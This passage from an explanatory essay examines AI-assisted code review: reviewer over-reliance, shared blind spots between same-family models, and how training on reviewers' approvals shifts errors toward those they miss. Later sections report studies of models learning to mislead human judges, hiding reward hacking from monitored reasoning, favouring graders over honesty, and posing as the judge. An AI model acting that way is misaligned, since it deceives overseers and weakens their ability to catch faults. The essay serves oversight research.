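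The calculation is rough because it combines an average with a median and assumes that the developers kept every correct flag. The two totals also may not be equal, since in the researchers' statistical model the odds of finding an issue with ChatGPT's review could be anywhere from half to twice the odds without it. Still, the developers' comments fit the same explanation. Those who worked alone commented on 484 different lines of code in total, compared with 371 for those who had ChatGPT's reviews. Tufano and colleagues also conclude that seeing the reviews first biased the developers.

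ChatGPT's reviews in that experiment date from 2024, and current assistants find far more bugs. Reviewers now have fewer misses to catch, but those misses are probably harder to spot, and newer papers have not settled whether reviewers catch them. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of code-review agents, bases its warning about over-trust on a single controlled experiment, whose findings match those of Tufano and colleagues. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of reviewers' views on AI-written code, still lists automation bias among the subjects that need controlled and field studies.

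Developers' preferences don't show how well they catch bugs with an assistant's help. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) had ten developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar try two versions of an AI review assistant. One presented its review at the start, while the other waited for questions, partly so that highlighted lines would not distract developers from the rest of the code. The developers generally preferred the upfront review, especially for large or unfamiliar changes, but the study did not measure how many bugs they caught. If highlighted lines do distract developers, the version they preferred makes them more likely to miss bugs.

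Tufano and colleagues published their materials and data, including ChatGPT's reviews, which may already provide some of the missing evidence. Anyone could use them to compare how often each group caught the planted issues that ChatGPT missed. With about 56 judgements per group, the comparison could detect a large drop in that rate but not a small one.

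## What changes when the assistant shares training with the model being checked?

Suppose the online shop's coding agent and review assistant run on the same language model. The agent wrote code that resends a payment request on the assumption that the first one failed, and the assistant may well approve those lines because it makes the same assumption. Any assistant misses some errors because they are hard to spot. A same-family assistant, built on the overseen model itself or on one that shares its developer, base model or training data, also tends to miss errors that it would have made itself. It will encounter many of these because the overseen model made every mistake in the code.

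In the running example, the assistant misses 20 of 100 errors and the reviewer catches a fifth of those, so 16 escape. If a same-family assistant misses 40 and the reviewer still catches a fifth, 32 escape. The lack of a flag is also weaker evidence that the code is sound. If the same-family assistant still flags 10% of sound code, a piece of code that had a 10% chance of a fault before the check has a 4.7% chance when it isn't flagged, compared with 2.4% with the original assistant.

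The reviewer may catch more than one-fifth of the errors the assistant misses. An outside assistant would have flagged the 20 additional misses, and the reviewer working alone finds 70% of errors of that kind. If she looks as carefully as she would alone, she could catch 14 of them along with the original 4, and only 22 of the 40 would escape. If seeing the assistant's output halves her catch, she finds 9 and 31 escape. She then catches 9 fewer errors, whereas the same loss of attention with the outside assistant meant only 2 fewer, so over-reliance does more harm when the assistant has blind spots the reviewer doesn't share.

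### Measuring whether two models make the same mistakes

The coefficient phi counts two models as failing together whenever both are wrong, even if they give different answers. The difference matters for oversight because an assistant that would have given a different wrong answer still disagrees with the overseen model and may flag its answer. The assistant is more likely to approve the answer if it would have made the same mistake.

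Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that makes this distinction, called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). It works on multiple-choice questions and has three steps:

1. Observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option. For each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products, then average over all questions.
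2. Expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. With accuracies *a* and *b* and *k* options per question, it is *a* × *b* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*) ÷ (*k* − 1). The second term assumes that wrong answers spread evenly over the wrong options.
3. CAPA = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected).

A value of 0 means no more agreement than accuracy alone would produce, and 1 means complete agreement.

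Suppose two models answer 100 four-option questions, always with full confidence, and each gets 80 right. Both are right on 70 questions and wrong on 10, and they choose the same wrong option on 8 of those 10. Observed agreement is 0.78. Expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 ÷ 3, or about 0.653, so CAPA is 0.127 ÷ 0.347, or about 0.37. If they had chosen the same wrong option on only 1 of those 10 questions, CAPA would fall to about 0.16. Phi would be about 0.38 in both cases.

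Goel and colleagues tested whether AI judges are lenient towards models that resemble them. They had 39 models answer 8,707 difficult questions, once with options and once in free text. They used CAPA on the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each model was to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answer. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. After controlling for the models' real accuracy, the correlations between similarity and marks were between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

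The effect also appeared between models from different families, so choosing a judge from a different family does not guarantee impartiality. However, these are correlations between overall scores, and they do not measure how many more wrong answers a similar judge accepts.

The same paper found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If that continues, a stronger assistant will catch more errors overall, but the errors it misses will increasingly be the ones made by the model it is checking.

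### Does a different developer help?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied which models make the same mistakes, using public leaderboard results for 71 models on HELM and 349 on Hugging Face. When two models on HELM were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

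Sharing a developer raised this agreement by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face, after controlling for accuracy and, on Hugging Face, for features such as base architecture. Sharing a base architecture added another 8 points on Hugging Face. Accuracy had a larger effect on HELM, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. A shop that buys its assistant from a different company than the one that developed the model being checked therefore removes one source of overlap, but accuracy remains a larger source if both models are among the best available.

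Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models from three developers, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs. The three were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Dividing by the design effect, a correction for clustered judgements, reduces their three votes to the equivalent of about 1.4 independent ones. When the researchers added three Gemini models, the average correlation between leading models from different developers was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among the Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was 0.07, but the small models were right 66% of the time.

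Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this. When the key is wrong on an item, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the judges appear to err together. If the key were wrong on 4% of pairs, three judges with a measured accuracy of 92% would show an error correlation of about 0.43, even if they otherwise erred independently. Mistakes in the key may also account for a larger share of the apparent errors of more accurate models, which could exaggerate the trend that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found. They are less likely to explain a second result from Hossain and colleagues. On a set of safety questions, the same three models were right only 71% of the time, and their errors still had a correlation of 0.60.

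Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 480 questions and found 16 questions that every model got wrong. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted far fewer, and the gap remained when the analysis included only one model per developer.

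The way models write might be a better guide than the developer's name to which models fail alike. Tieman and Markou (2026) tested this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* by running 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts through a file compressor. Two texts with many patterns in common take up less space when compressed together. They then removed the part of this similarity that came only from using the same characters equally often. Across ten unrelated benchmarks, pairs of models with less similar writing patterns were less likely to agree on wrong answers, even after allowing for accuracy and for differences in what the answers meant. The correlation averaged −0.22 and was negative on all ten benchmarks. Differences in meaning alone barely predicted agreement on wrong answers (−0.02).

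This method needs no answer key, so a company could use it to compare candidate assistants before knowing where any of them fail. But a correlation of −0.22 is too weak to predict much about a particular pair. Even among the 20% of pairs that differed most, models agreed on wrong answers more often than they would by chance.

### Favouring familiar text or missing the error

When an assistant is lenient toward a model from its own family, it may be favouring text that resembles its own, or it may be unable to recognise the model's errors. Researchers often call both "self-preference", but most experiments test only one.

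*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges favour answers from their own model family. Judges from four families of open-weight models compared pairs of answers from those families, and no judge saw an answer it had written. Answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from judges in their own family than from other judges. Much of this may come from familiarity, because judges found their own family's text easier to predict, and accounting for that cut the estimated family effect by 61%. The experiment shows that a same-family assistant may prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to quality, but it did not test whether judges overlooked errors. The finding therefore matters more for raters choosing between chatbot replies than for an engineer looking for bugs.

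Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two explanations. They took questions on which a judge had given a worse answer than another model, and measured how often the judge still voted for its own answer. They then replaced its answer with an equally poor one from a third model. A judge that favours itself should vote for the replacement less often, while a judge that can't tell which answer is better should vote for either about equally often. On average, inability to tell which answer was better accounted for about 90% of what earlier methods had counted as self-preference. On a set of general instructions, for example, one small Qwen model gave 37.6% of its vote to its own worse answers, only 4.9 percentage points more than it gave to the replacements.

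That eases the concern about favouritism, but it offers little reassurance to someone relying on a same-family assistant. The judges did badly on questions they could not answer themselves, and a closely related model under review would largely get the same questions wrong, so the assistant would let those errors through regardless of who made them.

A third effect depends on whether the model checks its code in the same conversation where it wrote it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to rate the correctness of code changes they had just written. In a new conversation, the models rated a working change above a faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model gave its rating in the turn after writing the change, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the change in a single response. The code was the same each time, so neither its style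 nor its difficulty can explain the drop. Telling the model that it had written the code had little effect by itself. Starting the review in a new conversation avoids this problem but leaves any blind spots from training in place.

### Same-family and outside reviewers on code and proofs

Using an assistant from the same model family may also have advantages. It may recognise habits that an assistant from another family would overlook, such as writing retries without checks. It may also raise fewer false alarms about conventions it shares with the model being checked.

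The broadest comparison goes against this. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of mathematical, logical and factual questions. They measured

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and the checker accepts 65 of its right answers and 15 of its wrong ones, then 81% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 11 points over the model's original 70%. Gains were largest when the checker came from another family and smallest when a model checked itself, and they shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. More accurate models also tended to accept a larger share of the wrong answers given by themselves or other models in their family, but a slightly smaller share of those from other families.

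Shared blind spots are one explanation, and another is that newer models already check their work as they answer. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from one recent family, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families. The errors left for a second check by the same model are then mostly ones that the first check missed.

On code, the skill of the reviewing model seems to matter at least as much as its family. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave 116 programming problems to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and to OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other's without running them, and returned a final program. The table gives the share of programs that passed hidden tests:

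| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude repaired 26 of Codex's 33 failed drafts. Codex repaired 21 of them itself, so reviewing its own work did not stop it from fixing most of the failures. Claude may have repaired more because it is the better programmer. On Claude's 10 failed drafts, Codex and Claude each repaired 3, so the outside model had no advantage. Ten drafts are too few to settle the question, but this comparison is fairer because the outside model was not also the stronger one.

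Codex also broke 13 of Claude's working programs. In assisted review, these mistakes would reach the engineer as false alarms, and she could reject them. The reviewers may also have solved some problems from scratch instead of finding the fault, an approach that would help less with a large codebase.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6, reviewing its own work in a fresh session, with GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models. Claude had written 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and had then inserted five errors into each. It had the best overall score on code, but all the outside models did better on the tutorials. The code result is weak evidence that having written the code helps a model find errors in it, because GPT-5.4 found slightly more of them (40% against 37%) when it also had the original request. Claude scored higher because a larger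 share of its comments matched a planted error.

The two models partly complemented each other. In the main comparison, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors. A second Claude review added only 8, while a review by GPT-5.4 added 29. Neither model found the other 65. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as one from each model, so the gain could again come from GPT-5.4's ability. The automatic scoring may also have treated the models unequally, because it compared keywords with Korean text and many of Claude's reviews were in English. More importantly, Claude inserted these errors on purpose, so the results show how well it finds faults in its own style of work. An experiment on shared blind spots needs errors that the overseen model made without noticing.

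In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 judged the correctness of their own and each other's proofs. On Gemini's proofs, the two were about equally accurate (91% for Gemini and 92% for o3). On o3's proofs, Gemini was right 89% of the time and o3 only 81%. The paper reports no evidence of self-evaluation bias. Gemini's results support that conclusion, but o3's are what a shared blind spot would produce. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), all but one of the models were worse at judging their own proofs than other models' proofs.

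*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) found that models judging university-level proofs favored their own family's proofs slightly at most, after adjusting for human experts' scores. Gemini scored its own family's proofs 0.03 higher on a 0-to-1 scale, and Claude and DeepSeek showed little or no such preference. General leniency was a much bigger problem. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90% of the proofs, while the experts passed 68%.

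Two models can share a blind spot because of common training data, even if they come from different developers. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* used 55 faulty patches to well-known software, all of which had passed the usual tests. Three Claude 5.5 models accepted at least 45% of them at every effort setting, although many of the faults lay in behaviour that the original request may not have required. The paper also tested how much of the official fix Claude Opus could reproduce from memory. Better recall was associated with accepting more of the faulty patches, perhaps because a patch that resembles a remembered fix looks right at a glance. If so, any two models that learned from the same public code could make this mistake, but the analysis was exploratory and covered only one model.

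### What nearly all models overlook

AI judges from different companies miss some of the same errors, such as content missing from the clinical notes that Fox and colleagues tested. Their paper also cites a benchmark outside medicine on which models compared an original document with an edited copy. The models caught inserted text reliably, but their scores fell by 57% on average for removed text.

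Fox and colleagues suggest that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to check, so they had the judge first list the facts in the consultation and then look for each one in the note. The most sensitive version flagged 37% of the notes with missing content and 6% of the complete ones. This is better than guessing, but the physician still has to find most of the gaps.

People may not share this weakness, judging by the physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues. If the shop's coding agent never wrote a check on who may issue refunds, an assistant from a different developer might well approve the code too. An engineer who remembers that only managers may issue refunds can notice the omission independently, because she knows a rule that is not in the code.

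AI reviewers of scientific papers also resemble one another more than people do. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Three AI reviewers, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made overlapping criticisms 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. Part of the difference may be because each AI reviewer could raise at most five points, and all three may have chosen the most obvious ones. The scientists' comments also revealed 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviewers that human reviewers did not share, including a poor grasp of a subfield's methods and losing track of material spread over several files. Still, about a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had made.

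These results agree with the comparison by Shi and colleagues, in which the models' errors overlapped more with each other than with people's errors. A human reviewer's judgement is therefore more valuable when the assistant comes from the same family as the model being checked, provided she still uses her own judgement.

### Assistants that learn from reviewers' verdicts

An assistant can also pick up blind spots from human reviewers. Developers often train assistants on human verdicts, and if reviewers overlooked an error, the training data label the faulty work correct. The assistant then learns to pass that kind of error. Testing it against more verdicts from the same reviewers would not reveal the problem, because it would score higher for repeating their mistakes.

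Dekoninck and colleagues trained a small model on their collection of more than 5,000 proofs, which 13 expert graders had marked as correct or incorrect. The model agreed with the graders' verdicts 88% of the time, close to the best large models. To estimate how reliable the verdicts were, the researchers had two people grade each proof in about a tenth of the collection. The two graders agreed in 90.4% of cases, which implies that each was wrong about 5% of the time if their mistakes were independent. But most disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error, and errors that both overlooked caused no disagreement. If some errors are hard for every grader to spot, the 5% estimate is too low, and the model would have learned to accept proofs containing those errors.

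A model can avoid some of the mistakes in its training labels. When Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, the larger models improved more on tasks where they were less similar to the smaller ones, probably because they already had knowledge that the smaller ones lacked. An assistant trained on human verdicts could likewise keep some ability to find errors that people miss.

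An AI model can also influence the human graders whose verdicts train another model. Partway through their project, Dekoninck and colleagues began showing graders a list of possible problems in each proof, written by the OpenAI model o4-mini. If graders paid less attention to problems the list left out, their verdicts would include o4-mini's misses as well as their own, and the new model would learn both. The researchers checked for bias and found no significant change in how often graders agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts. But they checked all the proofs together, so they could easily have missed a drop in how often graders caught the errors that o4-mini had failed to list.

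## Does training move a model's errors to where assisted reviewers cannot see them?

Reviewers' verdicts can also be used to train the model whose work they review. Suppose the supplier of the online shop's coding agent trains it by rewarding every code change that engineers approve. This discourages the bugs that an engineer or her assistant catches. But an approved change that contains the double charge gets the same reward as a correct one, so training does nothing to discourage that bug. After training, the agent may make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of the remaining ones will be joint misses.

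### What happens when approval is the reward

The agent doesn't need to intend any of this or even know that reviewers exist. Training just makes rewarded outputs more common and unrewarded ones rarer.

A standard formula shows how large the effect could be. In RLHF, developers usually reward good outputs but also penalise the model for moving too far from where it started. If training finds the best trade-off between the two, then for each possible output

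probability after training = probability before × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ *Z*

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and *Z* is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 100%. The formula comes from maximising the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. A smaller β lets training change the model more.

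Suppose 80% of the agent's code changes are correct, 20% are wrong, and reviewers miss 16% of the wrong ones, as in the running example. Approved changes get a reward of 1, caught errors get 0, and β is 0.5. The formula multiplies the probability of each approved change by exp(2), or about 7.39, and leaves that of each caught error unchanged. It then divides all the probabilities by 6.32.

| Share of all code changes | Before training | After training |
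|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.0% | 93.6% |
| Wrong and caught | 16.8% | 2.7% |
| Wrong and approved | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| All errors | 20.0% | 6.4% |
| Share of errors that escape | 16% | 58% |

The agent's true error rate has fallen by about two-thirds, but the supplier sees only the errors that reviewers catch, and those have fallen by five-sixths. The supplier will therefore think the agent is better than it is.

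Using assisted reviewers is still much better than using unassisted ones. If engineers without an assistant provided the verdicts and let 40% of errors through, the same training would leave errors in 10.7% of changes instead of 6.4%. If they used the same-family assistant from the earlier example and let 32% through, it would leave errors in 9.3% of changes.

Training also changes what a study of the reviewers would find. Before training, the engineer caught 20% of the errors that the assistant missed. Afterwards she catches only about 3% of them, because training has removed most of the ones she used to catch. The correlation (phi) between her unassisted misses and the assistant's rises from 0.41 to 0.71. An analyst who compared the two catch rates could easily conclude that she had stopped looking, even though she is as careful as before and the assistant has not changed.

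A test with seeded errors could mislead in the opposite direction. If the shop reuses seeds based on the mistakes the agent made before training, reviewers will still catch 84% of them, although they now catch only 42% of the agent's real errors. The seeds have to resemble the mistakes the trained agent makes.

### How hidden errors could multiply

The share of errors that escape review rises mostly because caught errors disappear. Escaping errors grow only from 3.2% to 3.7% of all changes. They receive the same reward as correct changes, so training leaves the ratio at 4 escaping errors for every 100 correct changes. Even if β were close to zero, escaping errors could not exceed about 3.8% of all changes.

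This reassuring result holds only if the agent can give a correct answer instead. The calculation treats all code changes as answers to a single request, while real training applies the formula to each request separately. Suppose the agent is always right on 80% of requests and always wrong on the other 20%, which are beyond its ability. On those requests, it can increase its reward only by making errors that reviewers miss. Training raises the share of these errors from 16% to 58% of its answers to those requests, or from 3.2% to 11.7% of all its answers. Caught errors fall by half, from 16.8% to 8.3% of all answers, so the supplier would see a large improvement even though the true error rate stays at 20%.

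Training also increases the share of errors that escape review if reviewers approve correct work less often than flawed work that looks good. For example, a safe way to retry a payment takes more code than an unsafe one, and an engineer may send it back because she finds it confusing. If reviewers wrongly reject one correct change in ten, correct changes receive an average reward of 0.9, while escaping errors still receive 1. Escaping errors grow to 4.5% of all changes with β at 0.5 and 9.8% with β at 0.1, as training replaces correct code with simpler code that contains a hidden fault.

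Finally, training may increase kinds of error that reviewers have never judged. In RLHF, the model that predicts reviewers' ratings (the reward model) can be badly wrong about unfamiliar outputs. Suppose it gives one rare kind of faulty code a score of 5 and everything else 0 or 1. If that code made up one in 10,000 changes before training, the formula would raise it to about a quarter of them. If reviewers rejected the code, the supplier would soon notice, but if they approved it too, the error could spread unnoticed.

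### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known experiment with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models on two tasks and asked people to judge answers the models gave before and after training. None of the judges had an AI assistant.

In the first task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second task, the model wrote short programs, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each one. They could run the program on their own test cases. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task, and nobody saw the same question twice.

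Human verdicts would have been too expensive for training, so the researchers used substitutes. They tried two reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot replies. In a pilot study for the programming task, people typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise.

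| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong answers accepted before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Judges' error rate before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Judges' error rate after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

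People approved more of the answers after training, but correctness barely improved. The odds that people accepted a wrong answer rose by a factor of 2.2 to 2.7. These figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they do not simply reflect a change in which questions it failed. In the invented coding agent example, the odds rose by a factor of 7.4, a much stronger effect than in the experiment.

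The judges were at least as careful with the trained models' work. They spent slightly longer on the programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training in general, caused the problem.

Training removed the kinds of program errors that simple tests reveal, and the human judges relied on simple tests. Before training, a faulty program usually failed the first test that a judge wrote. Afterwards, faulty programs could pass all three to five of a judge's tests. On one problem, the trained model's program passed every test the judge had written but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed at least one of the judge's. Faulty programs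 also became harder to read after training, which made judges more dependent on their tests.

### The dispute over that experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found serious problems in the reading task. The software cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the stories, so they could reward an argument for sounding right without being able to check whether it was correct. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

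They then repeated the training with the general reward model and a newer language model that could read longer texts, and gave both the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the model was earning more reward at the expense of correctness. In another run, they kept the newer model but restored the cuts. Accuracy stayed close to guessing but did not fall as the reward rose, so the cuts alone do not explain the original result.

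The original experimenters told Chandna and colleagues that they had deliberately limited the information, because real reviewers often can't read everything either. That is true of many reviewers, but it doesn't explain why the model being trained should lack the story too. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how far this experiment shows it happening in ordinary training.

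Their criticism fits the calculation about requests beyond the agent's ability. A model that has not seen the relevant part of a story can't learn to be right more often, so training can only make it sound more convincing. When the model could find the right answer and the reward model could check it, training mostly improved accuracy. The original reading result is therefore poor evidence about tasks a model can do, but it may be a better guide to tasks it can't do, which are the ones people are most likely to want help checking.

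The programming result has held up somewhat better. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, which could explain some of the loss of readability. But nobody has rerun the programming experiment with these faults corrected. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human judging for either task, so it is unknown whether the models from the corrected training would mislead people.

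### Shortcuts that the model stopped mentioning

Training can also hide errors from a reviewer who relies on the model's own account of its work. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a review assistant can search that text for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to this reasoning.

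Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run in which the training process could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty was the cause.

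These figures suggest that unmentioned shortcuts grew in number as well as in share. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the features associated with them, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. By comparison, errors that escape review grew by only a sixth in the basic calculation for the coding agent.

The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, and an automatic process applied the penalty without a human reviewer. The model also still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end. But the episode resembles the selection argument in one important way, because the penalty fell only on shortcuts that the model mentioned. An engineer whose assistant looks for admissions in the agent's reasoning would receive fewer flags after such training, and might take this as a sign that the agent had become more honest. If she judged only the code, the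 missing admissions would not affect her review, although she would have more shortcuts to find.

### Models that learn what their grader wants

Training could favour errors that reviewers miss without the model understanding why, but a model that can work out what its grader rewards could find such errors faster. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training makes models more inclined to follow their grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and left out safety training.

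It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a model is trying to please its grader or its developer, because the two usually want the same thing. The researchers therefore made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. If the grader's supposed wishes made no difference to a model, changing its beliefs about those wishes should not have moved its behaviour towards them.

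| Promises broken when the model believes that | Early version of o3 | Late version of o3 |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also tended to side more with the grader on harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. When the invented documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers, the results changed much less during training. This suggests that later versions had become more responsive to graders in particular, not to instructions in general.

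The late version kept its promise more often than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A more reliable reviewer would improve the behaviour of a model like this, at least where the model expects the reviewer to notice. The danger is in work where it has learned that the reviewer and her assistant notice little. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model following a flawed grader will pursue what looks correct over what is correct.

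However, the experiment did not test whether o3 could predict which errors a reviewer would miss. The grader in the documents was automatic, the model learned from explicit descriptions what the grader rewarded, and the behavior tested was breaking a promise rather than hiding a bug. The experiment makes it more plausible that a model could aim for a reviewer's blind spots, but it doesn't show a model doing so.

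### Training a critic alongside the model

So far, the assistant has stayed the same while the agent trained against it. If the assistant also learns, it can begin to catch the errors that training has made more common.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested a version of this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF is RLHF with an AI judge in place of human raters. One model learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged whether its answers were correct. In the comparison condition, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate condition, a critic first argued that the solution was wrong. The critic was the same model as the solver, and it trained in both roles at the same time. If the judge gave the solver a reward of *r*, the critic received 1 − *r*, so it gained by exposing errors that the judge would otherwise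 have missed.

Without the critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell, and the judge's verdicts became less correlated with the truth. Some of the solver's methods were crude. For instance, by the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its answers contained text that posed as the judge's comments. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and it increasingly accepted steps without justification.

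With the critic, the judge's accuracy stayed roughly steady for much longer, and the solver kept its gains. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the true answers. The two-point improvement is small. It matters more that the solver kept its gains, because where nobody knows the right answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

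Training the critic seems to have been essential. In preliminary experiments, fixed critics did no better than no critic. This is discouraging for the usual arrangement, in which a company buys a finished review assistant and then trains its agent on the verdicts of people who use it.

A critic that learns can also exploit the judge. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, because long arguments swayed the judge. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. With a weakened judge, the critic often bluffed and invented quotations even under a word limit. Letting the solver reply helped the judge, although the solver also became more aggressive. The paper also cites a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues with a similar set-up, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic increasingly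 misled the judge.

Even the well-behaved critic would be an awkward assistant for the engineer. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions but was rewarded more for objecting, and by late in training it rarely said a solution was right. If an assistant objected to everything, she would either stop paying attention to it or start rejecting sound code. If she rejected more sound code, correct work would receive less reward on average, which is one of the conditions under which hidden errors become more common.

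This experiment had no human judges, so it shows only that a trained critic can protect an AI judge. Some of what it protected against, such as text posing as the judge, would probably not have fooled a person anyway. None of the experiments that found a harmful effect of training used assisted human reviewers. Wen and colleagues had human judges but gave them no assistant, and the evidence from Google and from Højmark and colleagues came from automatic graders. For now, we can only calculate how quickly training on assisted reviewers' verdicts would shift a model's errors.

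### Refreshing the assistant between rounds

A developer that doesn't want to run a debate could instead update the assistant from time to time. Suppose the supplier trains the coding agent for a second round with the same rewards and β, starting when 6.4% of its changes are still wrong. If the review hasn't changed, errors fall to 4.2% of changes, and nine-tenths of those errors escape. If an updated assistant flags half of the errors that used to escape, errors fall to 2.6% of changes, and 1.9% of changes contain errors that escape.

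Examples to update the assistant with are hard to find, because the engineers' verdicts can't show which approved changes were wrong. The supplier needs other sources, such as customers' complaints, tests that simulate a payment timing out, or a slow second review of a random sample. Because training makes caught errors rarer, a larger share of the mistakes in such a sample will be new to the assistant, but the auditor will have to read more changes to find each one.

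Another option is to change assistants at random, which doesn't require anyone to find the escaped errors first. An error that escapes review with only half of the assistants earns an average reward of 0.5 instead of 1. With β at 0.5, one round of training would cut that error's frequency relative to correct work by 63%. With a single assistant that always missed the error, training would not reduce it at all. Replacing the engineers works in the same way if different people miss different errors. Neither change would reduce errors that every assistant and every engineer misses, so those would make up a growing share of the remaining errors.

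## Which ways of working keep the reviewer's judgement independent?

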